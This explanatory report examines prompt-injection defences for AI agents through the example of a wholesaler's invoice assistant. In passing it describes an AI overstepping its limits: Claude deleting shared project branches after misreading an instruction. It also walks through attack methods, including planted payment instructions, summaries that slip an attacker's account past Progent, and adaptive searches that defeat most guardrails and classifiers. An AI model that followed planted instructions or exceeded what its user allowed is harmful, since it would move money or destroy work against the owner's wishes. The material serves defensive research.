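| Read messages and attachments | Allow | Shared mailbox only | Mail server |
| Move a message | Allow | Three folders, no deletion | Mail server |
| Look up a supplier | Allow | Name, account and terms, one supplier at a time | Supplier database |
| Change a supplier's record | Deny | | Supplier database |
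| Draft a payment | Allow | Account on file; $2,000 per draft; $20,000 a month; eight-digit reference | Banking software |
| Release a payment | Bookkeeper only | One unchanged draft per approval | Banking software |
| Send email or use the web | Deny | | Mail server and sandbox |
| Anything else | Deny | | Every system above |

Many products also let users write rules in ordinary language in a file the model reads. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave, because a planted instruction can affect the model that interprets the rule. A $2,000 limit in the assistant's standing instructions is therefore only a guardrail, unlike the same limit in the bank's settings, which is a permission.

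Permissions also tend to widen with use. Wang and colleagues describe how each click on "always allow" extends what an agent may do, while products offer no systematic way to narrow it. The wholesaler could make every exception expire at the end of the day, so a permission granted for one unusual invoice doesn't last for years.

### Whose authority the assistant uses

NIST reports that giving agents personal or company credentials has become common, and objects that it destroys accountability. Giving the mailbox assistant the bookkeeper's password would be the quickest way to connect it to the bank, but the bank's log would then show the same name whether the bookkeeper or the assistant had created a draft. The assistant would also be able to release payments, as the bookkeeper can, so the permission table would no longer describe what it could do.

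Thakker would give every agent its own identity, and would decide what else it needs by asking whom it works for. An agent that does a job for the business gets permissions for that job. An agent that does a task for one person also carries that person's identity with each request, and may do only what both are allowed to do:

effective permissions = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions.

The mailbox assistant normally works for the business. If the wholesaler also lets staff give it tasks, the second rule stops the assistant from creating a payment draft for a warehouse worker who isn't allowed to create one. The rule works only if the worker has logged in, because an ordinary email doesn't establish who sent it.

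The credential should also expire. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If the assistant runs for ten minutes each morning, its token can expire after ten minutes, so a thief who copies it can use it for at most that long. A stolen key valid for a year could be useful for months. Thakker warns that short-lived tokens often come with a refresh token, which is a long-lived secret "by another name" because it can obtain new ones. He prefers tokens tied to the machine that requested them, because a copy won't work on another machine. Cowork gives its virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for each session, and Anthropic can revoke it without revoking the user's own token.

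Keeping the credential in a proxy outside the sandbox prevents the assistant from leaking it, but Thakker points out that the proxy then holds a lot of authority. If the proxy attaches the credential to any request the assistant makes, a hijacked assistant can use it as a confused deputy. If several assistants share one credential behind the proxy, no one can tell from the logs which one acted. The proxy therefore needs its own list of permitted destinations and a separate identity for each assistant.

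Firms also have to remove permissions they no longer need. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a risk framework from the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation. The risks include credentials that remain valid after their agent is gone, and "identity drift", where an agent's capabilities change but its authorisation doesn't. The wholesaler would have the first problem if it tried an assistant for a month and forgot to cancel its bank access. It would have the second if the vendor replaced the model with one that can write and run programs, but everyone still treated the product as an invoice reader.

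When one assistant delegates a task to another, the second should get only those of the first assistant's permissions that the task needs. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification under development, as one way to carry the original authorisation along a chain of delegation. In the three-agent experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the notification agent sent an extra email because planted text had reached it as part of a request. If that request had carried permission for only one Slack message, the email would have failed. The planted text could still have appeared in the Slack message, so narrowing permissions doesn't replace the separate channels that those researchers proposed.

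### NIST's ten tenets

NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which he wrote with two NIST colleagues and a researcher from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets together require that:

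- each agent has its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it;
- its access is minimal, temporary and revocable;
- people become involved when the stakes rise;
- what the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try;
- a record that the agent can't alter preserves its actions.

NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient". An attacker who gets past a guardrail can use all the access the agent has, and may also trick the agent into expanding that access. If separate software decides what the agent may do, a successful prompt injection changes only what the agent tries to do.

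Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions together. At the wholesaler, delegation means the warehouse worker's request carries the worker's identity. Least privilege lets the assistant draft payments but not release them. Policy separation keeps the rules in the banking software, where instructions in an email can't change them. Because access decisions are deterministic, rewording a refused request doesn't get it approved.

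An inflated invoice from a supplier on file still passes every identity check, so these controls don't replace the payment cap.

The tenets are also a starting blueprint based on comments and expert judgement, and don't measure how much any control reduces losses. The comments include more than 600 responses to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NCCoE, NIST's centre for applied cybersecurity. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans a practice guide and demonstrations with commercial products, which should give small firms more practical help.

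### When software summarises a long session

Some agents derive their permissions from the conversation. In Progent, for example, a language model writes rules for the user's request. This adapts the permissions to the task, but it depends on correctly identifying which words came from the user.

That becomes a problem in long sessions. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation nears the limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user, although a model had written it and it could contain text from documents and emails.

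In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The software then compacts the session, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and writes a new rule that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

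The researchers tested whether the summary's position caused this. The new rules named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary appeared as a user message, and in none of 28 when the identical summary appeared as a tool's output. In a separate test of sessions that continued after compaction, Progent had almost no effect. The attacker's action succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with it and 33 without it. Those tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model, as both the agent and the summariser.

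Stronger summarisers usually flagged planted instructions. Two newer models flagged the attacker's account in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. Fei and colleagues then had the attacker plant plain data instead. The user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice gave a different account number but contained no instructions. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o derived rules from the summary, they accepted the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.5. Rules derived from the user's messages never accepted it.

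A better summariser can't fully solve this. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the chance that the rules accept an account number from a legitimate notice, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the chance that they accept one from a forgery. If the system sees only text and has no record of who wrote it, then

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV,

where TV is again the total variation distance, here between what the system reads in the two cases. If the forgery looks exactly like a genuine notice, TV is 0, and the system must accept both equally often.

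In the proposed fix, the agent reads the compaction summary, while the rule-writing model reads only the user's messages. The software tags each message cryptographically when it arrives and keeps the messages unchanged and in order through compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of place, the software blocks all tool calls. In 40 attacked sessions, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. When the summary was supplied as a tool's output, the agent completed 19 of the 40 user tasks, compared with 27 without compaction. Most of that loss came from the summary itself, because the agent completed only 18 tasks with the same arrangement but no tags.

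The 91% figure comes from a modified version of Progent and is not a failure rate for Claude Code or Codex. The researchers generated Progent's rules separately from the summaries, which neither product's own permission system does. They had also changed Progent to write new rules for every request. The original version writes rules only once, so summaries can't affect those first rules, but the agent can do little beyond its first task. It completed a second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 after the change. In 20 live Claude Code sessions with a planted instruction, the product's own model described the instruction as one it had declined, and no rules named the attacker. When the researchers used a bare account field instead, the rules accepted the attacker's account in four of five sessions. OpenAI has changed the reviewer that checks Codex's actions, and since 15 October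 2026 it has attributed summaries to the assistant.

The fix also can't protect a user who tells the agent to pay whichever account the notice gives. The notice then determines where the money goes, so the firm has to verify that the notice is genuine.

The wholesaler's permission table is safe from all this because its limits are in the banking software and on the mail server. A temporary limit may not be safe if it exists only in the conversation. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the assistant in the morning not to pay a supplier until a dispute is over. A summary written in the afternoon might omit that instruction, so the bookkeeper should put a hold on the supplier's record instead.

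### What the approval figures measure

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. NIST warns that frequent requests wear people down, and compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login approval requests until the person accepts one to make the requests stop.

The 93% doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *a* the share of harmless requests that users approve, and *b* the share of harmful ones they approve. Then

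0.93 = (1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × *b*.

If one request in 1,000 were harmful, users could reach the 93% approval rate by rejecting every harmful request and approving 93.1% of the harmless ones, or by approving every harmful request and 93.0% of the harmless ones. The overall rate therefore doesn't show whether users catch harmful requests. It would prove that they had approved harmful ones only if more than 7% of all requests were harmful. The rejected 7% weren't necessarily harmful either, since a programmer who prefers another way of doing the job may refuse a safe command.

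The important figure is *b*, and measuring it requires a test in which somebody knows which requests are harmful. Wang and colleagues don't measure it, and they consider human involvement in agent security under-studied. They cite research on web browsers in which people clicked through more than 90% of certain security warnings. That figure has a similar weakness, because a harmless fault such as an expired certificate can also trigger a warning.

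Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 products as of April 2026. Of these, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write policies. None automatically checked each action against the user's original prompt, an approach many researchers favour. Wang and colleagues infer that human participation is the more reliable method. The counts support this only weakly, because an approval button is also easy to build and lets a company leave responsibility with the customer. Their better argument is that only the user knows some of the facts that determine whether an action is right, such as whether the bookkeeper really agreed to a new account.

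The wholesaler can estimate *b* by testing the bookkeeper. Over several months, the owner could mix 20 false drafts in with the real ones, some with inflated amounts and some repeating a paid invoice, and arrange for the bank to block them. If the bookkeeper approves three, *b* is about 15%. Suppose hostile messages fool the assistant 1% of the time. The chance that one gets past both is then 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.15%, which is below the 0.25% limit in the wholesaler's claim. If the bookkeeper approves half of the false drafts, the chance is 0.5%, which is too high. The calculation assumes that the false drafts are as convincing as an attacker's and that the two errors are independent, though a clever invoice might fool the assistant and the bookkeeper for the same reason.

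After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, which gives users a better chance of reading those that remain. The figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. Actions that no longer need approval run without human review, so they are safe only to the extent that the sandbox limits the damage they can do.

Anthropic also found that experienced users let Claude Code proceed without asking for approval about twice as often as new users did, but interrupted it more often while it worked. They may have learned which actions need attention and now watch the overall direction instead of each step. They may also have grown complacent after many uneventful sessions. People who distrusted the product may have stopped using it, which would make the remaining experienced users look more relaxed even if nobody had changed their habits.

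Interrupting works when harm builds up over several steps, such as when an agent starts rewriting the wrong part of a program. It can't stop a payment made in one tool call, and it requires someone to be watching. Anthropic calls this supervision fallible, since the user has to be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent is going wrong. The wholesaler's bookkeeper will be doing other work while the assistant reads the mail, so data from programmers who watch their screens are weak evidence of how well the bookkeeper would supervise it.

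### Which actions need a person

An approval request is most useful if the action is rare, hard to undo and legible, meaning that the person can tell from the request whether it is right. The cost and benefit can be compared roughly. Let *c* be the chance that the person catches a harmful request, *L* the loss if they don't, and *t* the cost of checking. Asking is worthwhile if

*h* × *c* × *L* > *t*.

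Suppose a check takes a minute and costs $0.50, and the bookkeeper catches 80% of bad requests. For a $2,000 payment, asking for approval is worth its cost if more than about one draft in 3,200 is harmful. For moving a message, where a mistake costs $1 to fix, asking is worth it only if more than 62.5% of the moves are wrong. Asking about message moves also makes the payment checks less useful, because the bookkeeper catches fewer bad requests as they get tired of being asked.

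The wholesaler might therefore divide the work as follows:

| Action | How often | Can the firm undo it? | Can the bookkeeper judge it? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a message to a folder | Many times a day | Yes | Yes | Allow and log |
| Release a payment | A few times a week | Often not | Yes, with the order alongside | Ask each time |
| Pay a supplier's new account | A few times a year | Often not | Only after calling the supplier | Call, then ask |
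| Run a script to compare statements | Monthly | Inside the sandbox | No | Sandbox, without asking |
| Send customer data outside | Never | No | Yes | Deny |

Fixed limits suit actions that the job never requires and actions that the person can't assess. The bookkeeper, for example, couldn't judge a request to approve a line of code. Fixed limits also work regardless of how attentive the person is, but they make no exceptions. The wholesaler's assistant can't draft a $3,500 payment even when it is genuine, so the bookkeeper has to enter it by hand.

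An approval request has to show the facts the decision depends on. For a payment, the banking software should display the supplier's name and account from the firm's records, and the payment amount next to the amount on the order. A summary written by the assistant isn't enough, because a hostile invoice may have influenced it.

NIST mentions that letting the user approve a plan for the whole task in advance can also reduce interruptions. At the wholesaler, the bookkeeper could approve a week's payments as one list. This saves time, but a wrong account is easier to miss among thirty lines than on its own, so the software should show any new account or unusual amount separately.

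Agents can also ask users for information, which an attacker may exploit. NIST warns that an agent could ask its user for a password and then impersonate them. The rules of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, warn against using such requests for sensitive information. The bookkeeper should never type a password into the assistant, whatever reason it gives.

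## Controlled experiments on guardrails

The wholesaler's permission table determines which accounts the assistant may pay, but it can't separate an honest $1,900 invoice from an inflated one, or a complaint from an order, because that depends on what the text means. Guardrails can do this, though not reliably, and their measured error rates vary widely depending on how hard the attacker in the experiment tried.

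### Four kinds of guardrail

An invoice might contain an instruction to copy a customer's address into the payment draft. Developers can try to stop the assistant from following it by training the model, changing how the software presents the invoice, scanning the invoice before the model reads it, or checking the tool call before it runs.

Developers can train a model to give instructions more or less weight depending on their source. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls this an instruction hierarchy. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. StruQ trains a model on texts with planted instructions, each paired with the answer the model should give if those instructions weren't there. SecAlign shows the model pairs of answers, one that serves the user and one that obeys the planted instructions, and trains it to prefer the first. Other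 developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's.

Marking changes only the text the model receives. Spotlighting adds marks that separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model to respect them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the invoice, so the model reads it last. Structured queries put instructions and data in separate fields, and StruQ combines them with training.

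Content classifiers scan the invoice first. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. They score each text, and the software blocks anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless invoices. Data Sentinel instead prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the invoice. If the model fails, the invoice probably contains instructions that interfered with the task.

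Action checkers compare a proposed tool call with what the user asked for. MELON does this by running the model a second time and asking it only to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the text the tools returned and not from the user's request.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They used the same loop throughout: propose an attack, try it, score the result, and use the score to improve the next attempt. Four kinds of attacker ran this loop:

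- gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change;
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own successes;
- search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts;
- people.

They tested eight of the defences with the search method on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The attacker had up to 800 attempts per scenario, and a scenario counted as a success if any attempt worked. All rows below use Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, because Meta-SecAlign is a separately trained model:

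| Defence | Scenarios lost to a fixed attack | Scenarios lost to adaptive search | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
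| Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded. The other four defences also failed, on different tests. Attacks using reinforcement learning beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case, although Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and they failed in 96% to 100% of cases.

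PIGuard protected best against attacks, but it cut the share of completed tasks by almost half. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching barely reduced task completion, but they gave Gemini almost no protection.

The conditions favoured the attacker, because the search received each classifier's confidence score after every attempt, which a fraudster sending emails wouldn't see. The researchers also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic, so the wholesaler can't use the table to estimate its own risk. The results also depended on the model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 47% with spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Both defences helped within the budget tested, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures too.

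People did better than the search. More than 500 took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and every challenge was beaten by at least one of them. On 29 scenarios that both faced, the participants together succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. Much of that advantage came from having many people try. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

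Most submissions failed. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, but only 0.4% did so with MELON added. In another, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was added. This is probably because different people tried the two versions, or because attackers reused what had worked before; the classifier is unlikely to have helped them.

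### Why fixed attacks were reassuring

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of the problem. With no defence, it resisted the fixed attack in every scenario, but attacks found by adaptive search succeeded in 75% of them. A defence that did nothing would therefore have scored perfectly if tested on this model with only the fixed attack.

Fixed attacks are also public, so developers train on them or on similar texts, and a classifier can learn their typical phrases without learning to recognise an attack. Many of the texts that got past classifiers in Nasr and colleagues' experiments read like ordinary office procedures, and a classifier strict enough to block them would also block many real procedures. Wang and colleagues reviewed 78 papers and found that 14 of the 37 on attacks used automatic optimisation, while tests of defences still relied mainly on handwritten templates.

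*AutoDojo* (2026) describes an inexpensive method in which a language model adapts the attack using few queries. The defence PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, only Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, also held up against the adapted ones. Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent's developers had tried to fool the model that updates those rules and succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

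An adaptive attack isn't an adequate test if its optimiser has no successes to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another training method, tested its defended models with a published attack optimiser. In most configurations, the optimiser never succeeded once. The paper doesn't report this as robustness and claims only that the method resists fixed attacks.

The word "adaptive" has also caused confusion. As He and colleagues point out, machine-learning researchers often use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who revises the attack after each attempt. A determined fraudster could do both, so a test that covers only one may be too easy.

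### Newer defences and stronger attackers

He and colleagues tried to improve the attacks that developers use to train models. Automatic attackers tend to find one trick that works and repeat it in different words, so a model trained on thousands of their attacks may learn to resist only that trick. In one comparison, an attacker called PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts during training, and a rival, RL-Hammer, succeeded in 33.39%. But the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

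Their method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking model for finding new strategies rather than new wordings. It also trains the assistant on individual tokens, because a single score for the whole task can teach it to give up whenever a text looks suspicious. On AgentDojo, attacks that adapted over many attempts succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases across three models, and the assistants completed nearly as many legitimate tasks as before. One of the attacks was a genetic search similar to the one that had broken most of the twelve earlier defences. This is a large improvement, but PIPETTE's developers tested it themselves, and the 2025 experiments showed how much a defence's results can change when outsiders attack it.

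Large developers now also use automatic attackers to train their own models. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini to measure how much protection training gives by itself. In each of 100 scenarios, up to 16 cooperating agents had 320 attempts to make the model call an unrelated tool. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 1% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10% and Gemini 4 Argon in 66%. Three open-weight models each resisted in 1%.

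Newer models are also better at attacking. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario when the attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in 87% of scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. So a firm can't assume that a resistance rate measured this year will hold next year, even if its own assistant stays the same.

The attackers' goals in this experiment were harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the assistant was booking a tutor. A model that has learned to recognise harmful actions might resist a theft more often than these figures suggest. That would do little to protect the wholesaler, whose assistant drafts payments all day, because a fraudulent draft looks like any other. Kurakin and colleagues recommend combining training with other defences.

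*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares guardrails with a check in ordinary software. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in the application's code held. It checked each answer before the user received it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Software can search for a secret it already knows, such as a password, but it would have more trouble catching an inflated invoice amount, because there is no fixed string to look for.

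### A classifier in place of the approval button

Guardrails can also prevent harm that doesn't come from an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the user's approval of individual actions. Anthropic had logged cases of what it calls overeager actions, in which Claude tried to help but went further than the user wanted. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a software project.

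Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without the classifier. For most other actions, the classifier, a separate model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. The software removes the assistant's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and the content of files and web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower pass, which reasons in writing, reviews what the first one blocked. If the action stays blocked, the assistant receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

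Anthropic measured both passes:

| Test set | Error | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by its employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic's statement that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviour comes from the 17% miss rate. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is much more certain. If one tool call in 1,000 were overeager, then out of 10,000 calls the classifier would stop about eight of the ten overeager calls and about 40 harmless ones. That ratio is tolerable because a false alarm usually means only another try.

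In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. At the wholesaler, a similar classifier might treat "clear the backlog" as permission to delete old orders. It also wouldn't be able to tell whether an account number came from the invoice or the supplier's record, because it reads neither, whereas CaMeL's labels identify the source.

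Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that compared the classifier with people. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

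The experiment directly measured *b*, the share of harmful requests that people approve, at about 86%. If the bookkeeper approved the same share, and 1% of hostile messages fooled the assistant, about 0.86% of hostile messages would get past both, more than three times the wholesaler's limit. But the testers had no project of their own at risk, and they answered far more requests than a bookkeeper who approves a few payments a week.

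Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The improvements under attack are modest but credible. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier and shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting. In a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

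In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09% succeeded with it off and the attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model. The effect of a guardrail was clearer for a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without a guardrail and in 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

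One outside result looks much worse. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in running computer systems, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions. Many of these were file edits, which never reach the classifier. The article is a second-hand summary, and ambiguous tasks aren't typical, but Anthropic's description confirms that edits inside the project skip the check. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same for most of its other apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

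### What guardrails add and where they fail together

Guardrails increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the search typically took 13 attempts to find a successful attack against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 with PIGuard, counting only the scenarios where it eventually succeeded. A firm is more likely to notice 46 strange invoices than 13, though an attacker can avoid this by practising on a private copy of the assistant. Classifiers also stop careless attackers who send the same known text to thousands of firms.

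They also cover work for which nobody can write a rule in advance. A permission can forbid deleting messages, but it can't limit an assistant to what the bookkeeper meant by "clearing the backlog". An action checker can try to judge that, and it did far better than the people did on the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A firm that refused to use any imperfect defence would often end up relying on approval from a tired person, which is also imperfect.

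But every guardrail misses something, and adding more of them helps less than multiplication suggests. If a content classifier and an action checker each protect the assistant, then

P(both miss) = P(the classifier misses) × P(the checker misses, given that the classifier missed).

Suppose the classifier misses 10% of attacks and the checker misses 17%. If their errors are independent, 1.7% of attacks get past both. If the checker misses every attack that the classifier misses, 10% get past both, and the checker adds nothing. Published tests usually give each guardrail's overall miss rate, which isn't enough to calculate how many attacks get past both.

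Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measured how often human reviewers also missed the dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier missed. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers rejected only 6 of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, so they were less likely to reject a command that the classifier had missed. Attackers can increase this overlap by choosing texts that pass every layer. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined.

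Auto mode reduces the overlap by keeping untrusted content away from the action checker. Text that hijacks the assistant then can't influence the checker directly, so the attack works only if the assistant's action looks like part of the user's request. This doesn't help when the attacker's instructions arrive through the user, as in Anthropic's February exercise, because the guardrails treat the user's messages as trusted.

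Wang and colleagues tested eight defences in their review and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some made the assistant up to three times as expensive to run, and others refused so early that the assistant couldn't do complex tasks. For the wholesaler, a guardrail makes most sense where a miss would do little harm or a fixed limit already caps the loss. For example, a classifier could flag suspicious invoices for the bookkeeper, with the payment cap limiting the loss from any it misses. If the firm later lets the assistant send email, it would need more than that classifier to protect the customer list.

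## What a measured attack success rate can show

A vendor might tell the wholesaler that attacks on its assistant succeed 0.1% of the time. That is below the 0.25% limit for *q*, the chance that one hostile message succeeds. Whether the wholesaler can use the figure as *q* depends on what the testers asked the assistant to do, what they tried to make it do instead, how much they knew about it, and how many times they tried.

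### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo is the benchmark on which researchers tested CaMeL, Progent and many guardrails. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, describe how they built it. They simulated four workplaces, each with tools that read and change its data. For each workplace they wrote user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Every user task paired with every attacker's goal in the same workplace makes one test case:

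| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The software puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to complete it. The text goes into data that those calls return, so an assistant that completes the task will read it.

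Ordinary code then compares the simulated data before and after the run. It checks whether the bill got paid and whether any money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because a planted text that fools the assistant might fool the judge too. They report three figures:

- utility without attack, the share of user tasks that the assistant completes when nobody interferes;
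- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal.

The attack success rate means little without the other two measures. An assistant that refuses every request has a rate of 0%, and so does one too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that weaker models often tried to follow the planted instructions but failed. Most models also lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack, so an attacker could disrupt the user's work without achieving the attack's goal.

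The success rate also depended on what the attacker knew. Against GPT-4o, a planted text that named neither the user nor the model succeeded in 45.8% of cases. The rate was 47.7% with both names right and about 23% with one of them wrong. The attacker used only one standard text for every case. Counting a case as lost if any of four texts worked raised the success rate by another 10%.

Success rates varied widely around these averages. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where the attacker controlled much of what the assistant read. No attack achieved one of the travel agency goals, because it required two unrelated harmful actions and the model often managed only one. With one simple defence, in which the assistant chose its tools before reading any untrusted text, attacks succeeded in only 7.5% of cases. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also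 enough for the attack. This is always true when the wholesaler's mailbox assistant drafts a payment, so the 7.5% average would be far too optimistic for it.

### New attacks on the same model

In January 2025 the US centre CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, showed how much an attack success rate can depend on the attacker. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks better than most models of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose from 11% with the strongest standard attack to 81% with the strongest new one.

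Both tests used the same model, so the whole difference came from the attackers. Because the testers had set some tasks aside, the 81% can't come from attacks tailored to individual tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, which suggests a criminal could prepare an attack without knowing much about the wholesaler's mailbox.

The centre also added attack goals that AgentDojo lacked, including running an untrusted program, copying all of a user's files and sending personalised phishing emails. It then examined five goals separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. Running a malicious script was both easy to achieve and very damaging. Stealing files succeeded less often but would do far more harm than a stray email.

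A firm can account for differences in harm by multiplying each attack's success rate by the loss a success would cause. Suppose one attack uses planted text to get a message filed in the wrong folder, which costs the firm $1, and succeeds in 20% of attempts. Another uses planted text to trigger a false $2,000 payment and succeeds in 0.2%. The average success rate is about 10%, which is far from the rate of either attack. The expected loss per attempt is 20 cents for the folder attack and $4 for the payment attack.

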